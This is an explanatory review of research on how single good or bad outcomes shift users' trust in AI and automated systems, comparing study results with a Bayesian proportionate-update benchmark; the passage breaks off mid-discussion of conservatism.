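# How a single good or bad outcome changes users' trust in an AI system and how dependable they think it is

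## What the ratings measure and how far one outcome should move them

People who use an AI system judge how far they can depend on it, and they revise that judgment as they see how its advice turns out. Doctors do this with software that estimates cancer risk, and drivers do it with software that steers the car. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have tracked these revisions since about 1990, mostly by asking users for a rating, letting the system get something right or wrong, and asking again. Hardly anyone disputes that ratings generally go up after a success and down after a failure, but researchers disagree about whether the changes are the right size. Some think users react far too strongly to a single failure. Others find that users change their ratings too little given the evidence, or that they react to how the task ended when they should react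 to whether the advice was right. There are also reasons to think that a large change is sometimes the correct response.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) begins with an invented case. Two medically identical patients, Mark and Brian, find blood in their stools. A clinical decision system puts both at very low risk of colon cancer and advises against a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera). Mark, who is anxious and fully insured, insists on one anyway, and doctors find and remove cancerous polyps. Brian cannot afford one and soon learns that he has colon cancer.

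Suppose a doctor who uses this system believed, before Brian's diagnosis, that it was right about 80% of the time. Should that estimate fall by about one percentage point, by ten, or all the way to 50%? And should Brian's case count for more than Mark's, given that the system made the same mistake in both? It helps to settle first what the doctor is rating.

### Trust, reliance, reliability and perceived dependability

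*Trust* is a user's willingness to depend on a system under uncertainty. This is close to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust within organisations as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See whose definition later studies often quote, instead defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. The two definitions mean much the same to someone filling in a rating.

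Lee and See insist on distinguishing trust from *reliance*, which is what the user does, such as following the advice or handing over the task. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour, with other factors interfering along the way. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

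Researchers can observe reliance without asking people how they feel. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had people estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, showed them a machine's recommendation, and let them answer again. If *A* is the first estimate, *R* the recommendation and *B* the second estimate, the "weight of advice" is (*B* − *A*)/(*R* − *A*). Someone who starts at 40%, sees a recommendation of 60% and settles on 45% has moved 5 of a possible 20 points, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. Love and colleagues treat this number as a measure of trust. But they also cite experiments in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability diverged from their use of it, which is a good reason to use separate terms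 for perceived reliability and reliance.

*Reliability* is the share of cases in which the system is right, whatever users think of it. *Perceived dependability* is the user's judgement that they can count on the system to do its job consistently. The psychologist Bonnie Muir brought the term into the field from research on romantic couples and placed it between "predictability" and "faith". Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, explains Muir's idea of dependability as the extent to which an operator can rely on the capability of the whole machine, rather than any one component. In the simulated milk-pasteurising plant that Lee rebuilt from Muir's experiments, one version of the pump always delivers 10% more than the operator requests, which makes it perfectly predictable but not necessarily dependable.

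Across three experiments, Lee found that ratings of dependability were generally the best predictor of overall trust, so the two are closely related. But they can differ, as when a doctor thinks an aid does its job consistently but is unwilling to depend on it where a single miss could kill someone.

### How researchers take the ratings

The best-known questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Users rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Two of them are "The system is dependable" and "The system is reliable"; others include "I can trust the system" and "The system is deceptive". Researchers reverse the scores on the negative statements, then average all twelve. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) reviewed about thirty measures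 and found that this was the most frequently used self-report scale among those for which researchers cite a source.

Jian and colleagues developed the scale from a list of 138 words. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped to remove and add words, and 120 people rated how closely the resulting 96 related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people compared pairs from a final set of 30 words for similarity, ten of these people with automated systems in mind. A cluster analysis (a procedure that groups similar items) then sorted the words, and the researchers wrote statements to match the groups. "The system is dependable" represents a group made up of "fidelity" and "loyalty", while "The system is reliable" represents one that includes "honesty", "promise", "friendship" and "love" as well as "reliability". A user who marks 6 out of 7 for "reliable" is therefore not estimating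 that the system gets six cases in seven right.

Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), a catalogue entry on the questionnaire, complain that the original work never reported how the words became statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements themselves. They add that the groups behind the final scale look like the ones for trust between humans. The questionnaire does respond to what it should respond to, though. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 270 people read a description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly, and those who read about good performance gave far higher scores in all three cases. (These were different people reading different stories, which is some way from one person changing their mind after one outcome.)

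Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original questionnaire skews answers towards the positive end. If the wording added half a point to every rating, subtracting the earlier rating from the later one would remove the bias. But if ratings bunch near the top of the scale, they can understate increases in trust. A user who starts at 6.5 out of 7 has plenty of room to fall but can rise by only half a point, however much more they come to trust the system.

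Muir and her colleague Neville Moray instead wrote questions that were each meant to measure one ingredient of trust. The dependability question, as Lee reproduces it, is "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" Users answer by putting a mark on a 100-millimetre line, with the lowest possible rating at one end and the highest at the other. Yang and colleagues replaced the pump with "automated decision aid", and *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* uses the same wording for a fully automated driving system. The set also contains a question on whether the machine responds similarly in similar circumstances, which Lee labels "reliability over time". It measures consistency, which a machine can have even if it makes the same mistake every time.

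Neither questionnaire is well suited to measuring the effect of a single outcome. Twelve statements after each of 40 trials would mean 480 answers, and the interruptions might themselves change users' trust. So researchers usually give the long form at the end of a block of trials. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, gave it after each of three sessions of two house-hunting tasks, so a change between ratings reflects more than one piece of advice. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a shorter option, with three statements from the Jian questionnaire: that the user is confident in the assistant, that it is reliable, and that the user can trust it. Scales that researchers make up for their own studies are more common than any of these, according to Kohn and colleagues, and often have a single question on how much the user trusts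 the system.

Yang and colleagues used a single-question rating of this kind. Seventy-five people studied 150 pictures and then, in 40 trials, tried to say which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, the participant chose a picture, saw which one an algorithm suggested, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust on a slider from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. *Trust adjustment* is the score after a trial minus the score after the previous trial, so 40 trials give 39 adjustments per person.

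A trust score of 74 out of 100 does not mean that the user believes the system is right 74% of the time. The algorithm was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group, and the three groups ended with average slider scores of 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6. Most of the rise on the slider therefore came between 70% and 80%, but on both of the longer questionnaires, which the same people filled in minutes later, most of the rise came between 80% and 90%. Scores that space the same differences in reliability so differently cannot all be probabilities. The groups were small and the answers varied widely, however, so chance may account for some of the discrepancy.

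Comparing users' judgments with probability theory requires asking them for a probability. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had participants answer, after every trial, "How likely do you think AI is to answer correctly on the next trial?" on a scale from 0 to 100, and separately rate from 1 to 5 whether they trusted the system and whether they could rely on it. Kohn and colleagues warn against collecting estimates of a system's accuracy and reporting them as trust.

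### Whether the advice was right and how the task ended

Mark and Brian received the same wrong recommendation but had very different outcomes. The *correctness of the recommendation* is whether the system's advice was right, whatever happened afterwards. The *final result* is how the task ended, which depends on the user and luck as well as the system. Right and wrong recommendations are both sometimes followed by good results and sometimes by bad ones.

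| | The task ends well | The task ends badly |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation was right | The system advises a colonoscopy, the patient has one, and doctors remove the polyps in time | The system advises a colonoscopy, the patient declines, and the cancer spreads |
| The recommendation was wrong | The system advises against a colonoscopy, and Mark has one anyway | The system advises against a colonoscopy, and Brian goes without |

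The mixed cases came up for most participants in the picture experiment. Seventy-two of the 75 at least once picked the wrong picture and kept it after the algorithm suggested the right one, and 63 at least once picked the right picture and kept it after the algorithm suggested a wrong one. Participants hardly ever changed their answer when the algorithm agreed with them.

Participants in that experiment received feedback only on their own final answer. But with only two pictures to choose from, they could work out whether the algorithm was right. For example, if their final answer was wrong and the algorithm had suggested the other picture, the algorithm was right. A user in this position can judge the system by the rows of the table. The columns add nothing about its reliability, because within a row the final result depends only on what the user did or, outside the laboratory, on luck.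 On that reasoning, the doctor should lower the system's rating by the same amount for Mark as for Brian, once it is clear that both recommendations were wrong.

### The proportionate update

Given a few assumptions, we can calculate exactly how far one bad outcome should lower a rating. The standard tool is the Beta–Bernoulli model. "Bernoulli" refers to an outcome with two possible values, here right and wrong, and "Beta" refers to a family of curves that describe how someone spreads their belief over all the reliabilities a system might have. The arithmetic only involves counting, so it can be done without working with the curves directly.

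Write *m* for the reliability that the user believes the system to have. Write *n* for the *prior strength*, the number of imagined past cases to which the user's starting belief is equivalent. The user then stands where someone would stand who had watched *n* cases and seen the system get a share *m* of them right, which makes *nm* successes. One more success gives *nm* + 1 out of *n* + 1. One failure leaves *nm* out of *n* + 1. Subtract the starting belief *m* from each, and the changes are:

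- after a success, a rise of (1 − *m*)/(*n* + 1);
- after a failure, a fall of *m*/(*n* + 1).

This is the *proportionate update*, the change in belief that follows from the evidence under probability theory. Biswas and colleagues use the same rule in a form that covers a series of outcomes. To get the change in belief after each outcome, they score the outcome as 1 or 0, subtract the current belief, and divide by the prior strength plus the number of outcomes so far, including that one.

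For the doctor who believes the success rate is 80%, a prior strength of 10 means 8 successes in 10 imagined cases. One more success raises the belief to 9 in 11, or 81.8%, and one failure lowers it to 8 in 11, or 72.7%. With a prior strength of 100, a success raises it to 80.2% and a failure lowers it to 79.2%. So after Brian's diagnosis, a fall of seven points and a fall of less than one point can both be exactly right, for doctors with different prior strengths. A fall to 50% would be right only for a doctor whose prior strength was less than 2.

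The imagined cases need not be cases the doctor saw. Someone who has read a large clinical trial of the system may have a high prior strength on the first day, while someone who has used it casually for a year may have a low one. Researchers have to estimate prior strength for each person, for example by asking in advance what they would believe after a hypothetical success or failure.

| Believed reliability | After one success (*n* = 10) | After one failure (*n* = 10) | After one success (*n* = 100) | After one failure (*n* = 100) | Size of fall ÷ size of rise |
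|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36.4% | 27.3% | 30.7% | 29.7% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 54.5% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 |
| 80% | 81.8% | 72.7% | 80.2% | 79.2% | 4 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 81.8% | 90.1% | 89.1% | 9 |

The last column matters for the dispute over overreaction. Dividing the fall by the rise cancels the prior strength and leaves *m*/(1 − *m*). A user who thinks a system is right 80% of the time should therefore lose four times as much belief after a failure as they gain after a success, and at 90% nine times as much, because they learn little from a success they expected. The frequent small rises and rare large falls also balance. At 80% and a prior strength of 10, eight rises of 1.8 points offset two falls of 7.3 points. At 80%, it takes four successes in a row to undo one failure, whatever the prior strength. If the user thinks the system is usually wrong, a success should move belief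 more than a failure.

So the common finding that failures move ratings more than successes do is not, by itself, evidence of bias, because an unbiased user would produce it too. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found something like the predicted pattern with a robot that cleared a table. In a model fitted to people's ratings, the higher their trust had been, the more it fell after a failure and the less it rose after a success. That fits the benchmark, though any scale with a top and a bottom would push ratings in the same direction.

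One sign of bias is that no single prior strength explains both how far a user's trust falls after a failure and how far it rises after a success. Suppose a user at 80% falls to 60% after a failure. That is the right move for a prior strength of 3, which should also produce a rise to 85% after a success. If the user rises only to 82%, the implied prior strength is 9. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), by Guo and Yang, describes a model that can represent this mismatch. Each success adds one weight to the tally of successes, each failure adds another to the tally of failures, and the two weights can differ. With a prior strength of 9, the user in the example has counted one failure as three. Even with equal weights, failures move trust more than successes whenever trust is above the midpoint, so only the extra weight on failures goes beyond what the evidence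 warrants.

Guo and Yang apply this arithmetic to trust itself, but the benchmark strictly concerns beliefs about reliability. How much of it applies to a trust slider depends on how the slider relates to belief. If the relationship is linear, each point of believed reliability moves the slider by a fixed amount, perhaps half a point, perhaps two. That amount is unknown, so a 20-point drop on the slider does not show that belief fell too far. The ratio of fall to rise is still the same on the slider as in belief, because the unknown amount cancels, but calculating the expected ratio requires knowing the believed reliability. If the relationship is curved, the slider does not preserve the ratio either.

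The proportionate update depends on how reliable the user believes the system is, so a user can be badly wrong about a system and still respond proportionately to each new outcome. (Lee and See use the term *calibration* for whether trust matches what the system can do.) Later outcomes should also matter less, because each one adds to the number of cases behind the user's belief. If a doctor starts with a prior strength of 10 and still believes the system is 80% reliable after 39 cases, a failure in the fortieth should lower that estimate by 1.6 points, whereas a failure in the first would have lowered it by 7.3. An average over a long series of trials therefore combines adjustments that should differ in size.

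### What the benchmark assumes

The formula treats cases as independent, meaning that for a given level of reliability, an error in one case doesn't make an error in the next more likely. But real errors often cluster. If a diagnostic aid misreads every scan from one badly adjusted machine, ten errors in an afternoon are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

The plain count also assumes that reliability is fixed. Biswas and colleagues kept it fixed by scripting their simulated assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. They acknowledge that the accuracy of real systems fluctuates and depends on context, which would have made an exact benchmark impossible. A user who suspects that last month's software update changed the system has good reason to give earlier outcomes less weight, which in effect lowers the prior strength.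 The plain count also treats every failure as a single case, even an error that reveals the system to be faulty throughout.

The last assumption, that the user can see whether the recommendation was right, is the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. Biswas and colleagues showed their participants the correct answer after every trial because they could not otherwise distinguish reactions to the AI's performance from uncertainty about the task, but the doctor gets no such feedback. If "very low risk" means that one patient in 200 has cancer, even a flawless system will give that verdict to a patient with cancer about once in every 200 times it gives it, and Brian might be that patient. Yang and colleagues count both recommendations in their story as wrong, which is fair for a yes-or-no decision about a colonoscopy, but a doctor who sees only Brian cannot tell a bad estimate from bad luck.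 The doctor may also see a lopsided sample, because patients whom the system rightly sends home stay healthy and have no reason to return, while those it wrongly sends home come back ill. Someone who applied the formula correctly to every returning case would still end up believing the system is worse than it is.

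## The view that one failure costs an AI system too much trust

Researchers who study automation have long held that trust in a machine is slow to build and quick to lose. Some also argue that people lose more trust than they should after a failure, and so give up on systems that would have served them well. To support this, they need to show that trust falls by more than the failure justifies or, better still, that users make decisions that leave them worse off. Showing that trust falls faster than it rises isn't enough, because a user who thinks the system is usually right should lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success.

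### Pump faults in a simulated plant

The idea goes back to an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. As Yang and colleagues describe it, participants ran a simulated pasteurising plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped steeply after each fault.

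Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted it for fighter pilots and give the original as:

*T*(*t*) = 0.570 *T*(*t* − 1) − 0.740 *F*(*t*) + 0.296 *F*(*t* − 1) + 0.062 *P*(*t*) − 0.013 *P*(*t* − 1)

*T*(*t*) is trust on trial *t*, on a scale from 1 to 10. *P* is the performance of the operator and the automation together, as a percentage of the best possible. *F* codes the size of the fault as 1 if the pump is off by 15%, 2 for 20%, 3 for 30% and 4 for 35%. A 35% fault lowers trust by 4 × 0.740, or almost three points, on the trial where it happens, before counting any effect of lost output. That is about a third of the scale's range, though trust can recover in the equation once the pump works properly again.

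A proportionate update is much smaller than this. Suppose an operator starts with a belief of 50% and a prior strength of 2, which is close to having no opinion. After 25 good trials, the belief is 26 in 27, or 96.3%. One bad trial then lowers it to 26 in 28, or 92.9%, a fall of about 3.4 percentage points.

The comparison is suggestive but doesn't settle much, because nobody knows how much belief a point of trust represents. Also, a pump that suddenly delivers the wrong amount may well have broken, and an operator who suspects this has good reason to distrust it at once.

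### Expecting machines to be perfect

People may judge a machine's error harshly because they expect machines to work perfectly but know that humans make mistakes, so the machine's error surprises them more. Later researchers associate this explanation with Dzindolet and colleagues, and researchers call the expectation the "perfect automation schema". In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey cite Dzindolet and colleagues' 2003 experiments and those of Lee and Moray as evidence that a single failure can reduce trust dramatically.

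High expectations of an AI system would make trust fall steeply after a failure, but they would also partly justify the fall. If people are making a mistake, it may be their initial belief about the system.

The schema also implies that users trust the machine more than a human adviser at first, but less after each has failed once. This is harder to excuse. Under the proportionate update, if the prior strength is the same for both advisers, the one that started higher must stay higher. The order can reverse only if the user gives the machine's failure extra weight or had a lower prior strength for the machine. For example, a machine that starts at 95% with a prior strength of 4 falls to 76%, while a human who starts at 85% with a prior strength of 16 falls only to 80%. So a reversal is good evidence of a double standard, unless users have had less experience with machines of that kind.

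### Twenty correct diagnoses for one wrong one

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides the best-known estimate of how long trust takes to recover after a failure. In its second experiment, 88 engineering students looked after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a blocked valve, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis and would manage the fault itself if the student agreed. Students could first check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

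There were four groups of 22. In two of them, the aid gave 5 correct diagnoses before a wrong one ended the session, and in the other two it gave 20. One group in each pair also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The students rated their trust in the aid from 1 to 10 before each half-hour block and again at the end. To avoid hinting at the purpose of the experiment, the researchers hid this question among 17 others about the aid and the rest of the system.

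Manzey and colleagues analysed the trust ratings of the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses, and show the averages only in a graph. In the group with no early failure, trust was high after training and rose over the first three blocks. The wrong diagnosis at the end then lowered it to slightly below its starting level. In the group with an early failure, trust fell sharply and was still low five correct diagnoses later. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level, and the second failure lowered it again, though by less than the first. Manzey and colleagues conclude that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure.

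Needing 20 successes to make up for one failure may be about right. A user who starts out believing that an aid is right 80% of the time needs four successes to offset a failure, and one who believes it is right in 20 cases out of 21, or about 95% of the time, needs 20. The second belief was sensible here, because the aid did get 20 out of 21 cases right before its last failure. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey add in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment, that the students had seen only correct diagnoses during practice and knew that the aid's reliability was high but not perfect. The lasting gap between the groups isn't a sign of bias either, since one group had seen a failure and the other had not.

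The group without an early failure provides better evidence of overreaction. These students saw 20 successes and then one failure. Anyone who initially believed that the aid was right less than 95% of the time should have finished with a higher opinion of it, yet average trust finished slightly lower than it started. Trust ratings alone can't show whether the students initially expected more than 95% accuracy, which is possible after a flawless practice session, or wrongly let one failure outweigh 20 successes.

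### Choosing the worse forecaster

A bad choice is much easier to recognize than a trust rating that has fallen too far. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which people could earn money from the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human. The model forecast better in all five.

In Study 1, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used information such as test scores, essay quality and work experience to forecast each applicant's percentile rank among classmates. Before any money was at stake, one group made 15 forecasts and saw how far off they were. A second group saw 15 forecasts by the model, a third saw the model's forecasts alongside their own, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count in ten paid rounds, which paid a dollar for each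 forecast within 5 percentiles of the applicant's actual rank.

The other studies changed one thing or another:

- In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both the model's forecasts and their own, and the researchers tried three different payment rules.
- In Studies 3a (410 people) and 3b (1,036 people), participants ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. They had 10 practice forecasts and one paid one, and the model's errors were about half as large as theirs.
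- In Study 4, 354 people returned to the business school task but chose between the model and another person. Each was matched with someone from Study 1 and saw whatever that person had seen.

The table gives average earnings from each forecaster and average confidence on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("a lot"). It leaves out Study 2, which had no comparison group because everyone saw both forecasters.

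| Study | Pay from the model | Pay from the human | Confidence in the model: saw neither | Confidence in the model: saw only the model | Confidence in the human: saw neither | Confidence in the human: saw only the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.78 | $1.38 | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| 3a | $0.48 | $0.31 | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| 3b | $0.49 | $0.30 | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
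| 4 | $1.79 | $1.38 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Dietvorst and colleagues found in all four studies that everyone who had seen the model forecast, taken together, had significantly less confidence in it than those who had not. Seeing the human forecast significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, although the human's errors were larger than the model's.

People's choices followed the same pattern. In all four studies, those who had seen the model forecast were significantly less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. When the researchers counted only those who had seen the model do better, the difference was still significant in three of the four studies, all but Study 3a. The researchers chart the share of each group that chose the model,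 but give figures for only one comparison, from Study 3b. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 55% of those who had seen it forecast chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

Leaving the model for a forecaster who looks worse is stronger evidence of error than a fall in trust. A large drop in a trust rating can be the correct response, but the choice between two forecasters should depend only on which looks better, however much faith in the model has fallen. In Study 1, relying on their own forecasts cost participants an average of 40 cents out of a possible $1.78.

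People's choices also didn't match their own estimates very well. Those in Study 1 who saw both forecasters estimated, on average, that the model came within 5 percentiles 37% of the time and that they themselves did 32% of the time. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Some may have enjoyed relying on their own forecasts, but that can't explain the choices in Study 4, where the human was a stranger.

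It is less clear that people's *beliefs* about the model fell too far. In Study 1, people who saw neither forecaster guessed that the model came within 5 percentiles 47% of the time, and those who saw only the model guessed 28%. The real figure, going by the payouts, was about 18%, so seeing the model forecast made people's estimates more accurate, though still too high. The results of Study 3b were mixed. People who saw neither forecaster expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who saw it forecast expected 15 or 16, and the real number was 6. But seeing both forecasters made people's estimates of the model's average error less accurate. They guessed 6.5 ranks, while people with no experience of the model guessed 5.1, and the real figure was about 4.4.

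A rough calculation shows a double standard more clearly. Suppose the people in Study 1 who saw neither forecaster believed what everyone else believed at the start. Then 15 forecasts by the model, about 18% of them close enough to earn a dollar, moved the average estimate of its success rate from 46.5% to 28.2%. That is what the proportionate update gives for a prior strength of about 9. People who saw only their own forecasts, of which about 14% were close enough, moved from 37.0% to 27.2%, which implies a prior strength of about 20. The same sums for Study 4 give 19 for the model and 41 for the human. In both studies, then, a forecast by the model counted about twice as heavily against the starting belief as a forecast by a human. (This uses group averages, and it assumes that the practice forecasts were about as accurate as the paid ones.)

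The humans in Study 1 showed no sign of improving with practice. Their forecasts were off by an average of 26.7 percentiles in the practice rounds and 26.6 in the paid rounds. Yet participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at getting better with practice. They might have defended the difference on those grounds, because if humans did improve, their early errors would be less useful for predicting how accurate their later forecasts would be.

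The results also give some reason to doubt that people expect perfection only from machines. Participants in Study 3b who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get five times as many states exactly right as it did, and they expected themselves to get nearly eight times as many exactly right as they did.

Participants in these studies saw 10 or 15 forecasts, most of them wrong by any strict standard, so nobody was reacting to a single failure. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that experience with an imperfect model can lead people to choose a worse alternative. This makes it plausible that one bad outcome can do the same, but doesn't prove it.

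### A robot that apologises

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) did measure trust after individual outcomes. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks meant to resemble jobs on a building site. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and went to count the bricks left in storage in the other. In each task it first succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, after each of these events.

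| | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

Participants' average trust score was 65.3 before they worked with the robot. In the fetching task, the success raised trust by 11.2 points and the failure lowered it by 19.5. Naderi and colleagues call the decrease a sharp drop, and it left trust below its starting level.

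The fall after one failure is also almost exactly what the proportionate update would give if the scores were beliefs about reliability. A rise from 65.3% to 76.5% after one success implies a prior strength of about 2, which seems reasonable for people who had only read a short document about the robot. The success raises that strength to about 3, so one failure should then lower belief by 18.7 points, and the actual fall was 19.5. The scores aren't probabilities, so the close match may be luck, but a fall that looks dramatic on a graph can still be proportionate when people have little evidence.

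The apology is harder to reconcile with the benchmark. The apology gave no evidence about how often the robot succeeds, but trust rose by 8.6 points afterwards, nearly as much as it had after a real success. In the fetching task, scores on the questions about warmth and interaction returned to the high 70s after the apology, while those on competence and consistency only reached the low 60s. So part of the trust people lost and regained was about the robot's manner. Every participant received the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have recovered without one.

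### Whether people are harsher because it is a machine

If the double standard that Dietvorst and colleagues found is really about algorithms, it should persist when algorithms are the normal way of doing a job. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested this in two studies with 1,199 people. In the first, participants read about a college that tested its admissions process by having 100 old applications reviewed again. Thirty came from students who had gone on to fail, and the reviewer, either a human officer or an algorithm, missed 16 of them. The researchers also varied which of the two was the usual reviewer. They said the usual one had done the job for ten years, was the choice of 85% of the field, and was essential to keeping the system running. The second study used a similar story about a company checking loudspeakers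 for defects, where the inspector missed 12 faulty speakers out of 30.

Participants rated from 1 to 6 how serious the mistakes were and how much they worried about continued use. They then recommended either a human or an algorithm for the future. The table shows the average of the two ratings and the share of participants who recommended whichever had made the errors.

| | Severity: human erred | Severity: algorithm erred | Still recommended: human erred | Still recommended: algorithm erred |
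|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, human usual | 4.23 | 5.01 | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, algorithm usual | 4.60 | 4.91 | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, human usual | 4.68 | 5.36 | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithm usual | 4.93 | 5.16 | 7% | 31% |

When humans were the usual choice, participants were several times as likely to stick with a human who had made errors as with an algorithm that had made the same ones. When algorithms were the usual choice, participants were about equally likely to stick with either in the admissions story, and more likely to stick with the algorithm in the loudspeaker story. Most of the change in the admissions story came from participants being less forgiving of the human. The share who stuck with the human fell from 55% to 18%, while the share who stuck with the algorithm rose only from 11% to 19%.

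Tariq and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like aversion to algorithms is aversion to whatever is not the established option. That aversion may be partly reasonable. Ten years of use across most of an industry is evidence that something works, and it should strengthen a user's prior, so that one bad test result counts for less. Being essential to the system is a reason not to rush into replacing something, but it isn't evidence of reliability. The researchers varied these details together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. When the algorithm was described as the usual choice, participants still judged its errors to be more serious than the human's, although the gap shrank by more than half in both studies.

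These participants read about invented cases. In three online experiments published in 2022, 823 people instead received advice over ten trials, on loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers of a reactive mineral. The researchers described the source as an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced human colleague, each more than 90% reliable. For half of the participants, the seventh piece of advice was blatantly wrong, such as a recommendation to grant a full loan to someone with no job and heavy debts. At the end, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100.

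Participants trusted the human colleague more than the AI in all three experiments, by 85 to 76 for loans, 83 to 66 for X-rays and 79 to 67 for the mineral. If they had expected machines to be perfect, their trust in the AI should have started higher than their trust in the colleague and fallen further after the mistake. For loans and X-rays, the researchers also looked for signs that people forgave the human's mistake more readily than a machine's, and found none.

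In the loan experiment, one mistake also lowered perceived reliability by only 3.7 points. People who saw ten correct recommendations rated the adviser 86.4% reliable on average, and those who saw nine correct and one wrong rated it 82.7% reliable. If people's prior belief carries as much weight as *n* observed cases, changing one of ten outcomes should change their final belief by 1/(*n* + 10), so the observed drop implies an *n* of about 17. That is an unremarkable prior strength for people who had just read that the adviser was more than 90% reliable.

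Two features of the design may have hidden a double standard. The researchers presented the human colleague as experienced, whereas earlier experiments had often used a non-expert, and this may have raised trust in the human from the start. They also excluded 77 people who followed the blatantly wrong advice exactly, because they couldn't tell whether these people were inattentive or too trusting. If some trusted their adviser too much to notice the mistake, the exclusions removed the participants whose trust the mistake had damaged least.

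## The view that users change their ratings too little

The opposite of overreaction is *conservatism*, which means changing a belief in the right direction but by less than the proportionate update. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote about it in 1968. A conservative user takes too long to learn what a system is like. Suppose a user initially believes, with a prior strength of 4, that an assistant is right 70% of the time, and the assistant then gets only 3 of its first 10 answers right. The proportionate update lowers the belief to 41%. A user who moves half as far still believes the assistant is right 56% of the time.

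Biswas and colleagues mention several possible causes. People may take in only part of the evidence because attention takes effort. They may estimate how informative an outcome is from a few rough mental samples, or average the new evidence with what they already believed. These explanations mostly apply equally to good and bad news, so a conservative user should be slow both to gain and to lose faith in a system.

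### Asking people how they would react

The best evidence for conservatism about AI comes from an experiment that Biswas and colleagues published in February 2026. They recruited 240 American adults online, and each person did ten rounds of each of three tasks: grammar (where the simulated assistant was right 30% of the time), travel planning (60%) and questions about pictures (90%). The assistant's errors came at random points, and the order of the tasks varied between participants.

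In each round, participants either answered the question themselves or handed it to the assistant. Either way, they then saw the correct answer and restated their belief about the assistant. Each of the 7,200 rounds therefore has a stated belief before and after the outcome. The benchmark applies directly to these beliefs because they are about reliability.

Before each task, the researchers asked each person how likely the assistant was to be right, and how likely they would think it was to be right if its next answer were correct or if it were incorrect. They used these three answers to estimate the strength of the person's prior.

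The proportionate update gives (*nm* + 1)/(*n* + 1) as the first answer and *nm*/(*n* + 1) as the second, so the gap between them is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever the starting belief *m*. If a person answers 85% and 65%, the gap is 0.20 and their prior strength *n* is 4. If the answers are only two percentage points apart, *n* is 49.

The two answers also determine what the starting belief should have been. For 85% after a success and 65% after a failure, it is just over 81%. If the person had instead started at 75%, each outcome would have moved them by ten points. No prior strength fits that, because at 75% the fall after a failure should be three times the rise after a success. Some people's answers made even less sense. For example, some rated the assistant lower after a correct answer than after an incorrect one.

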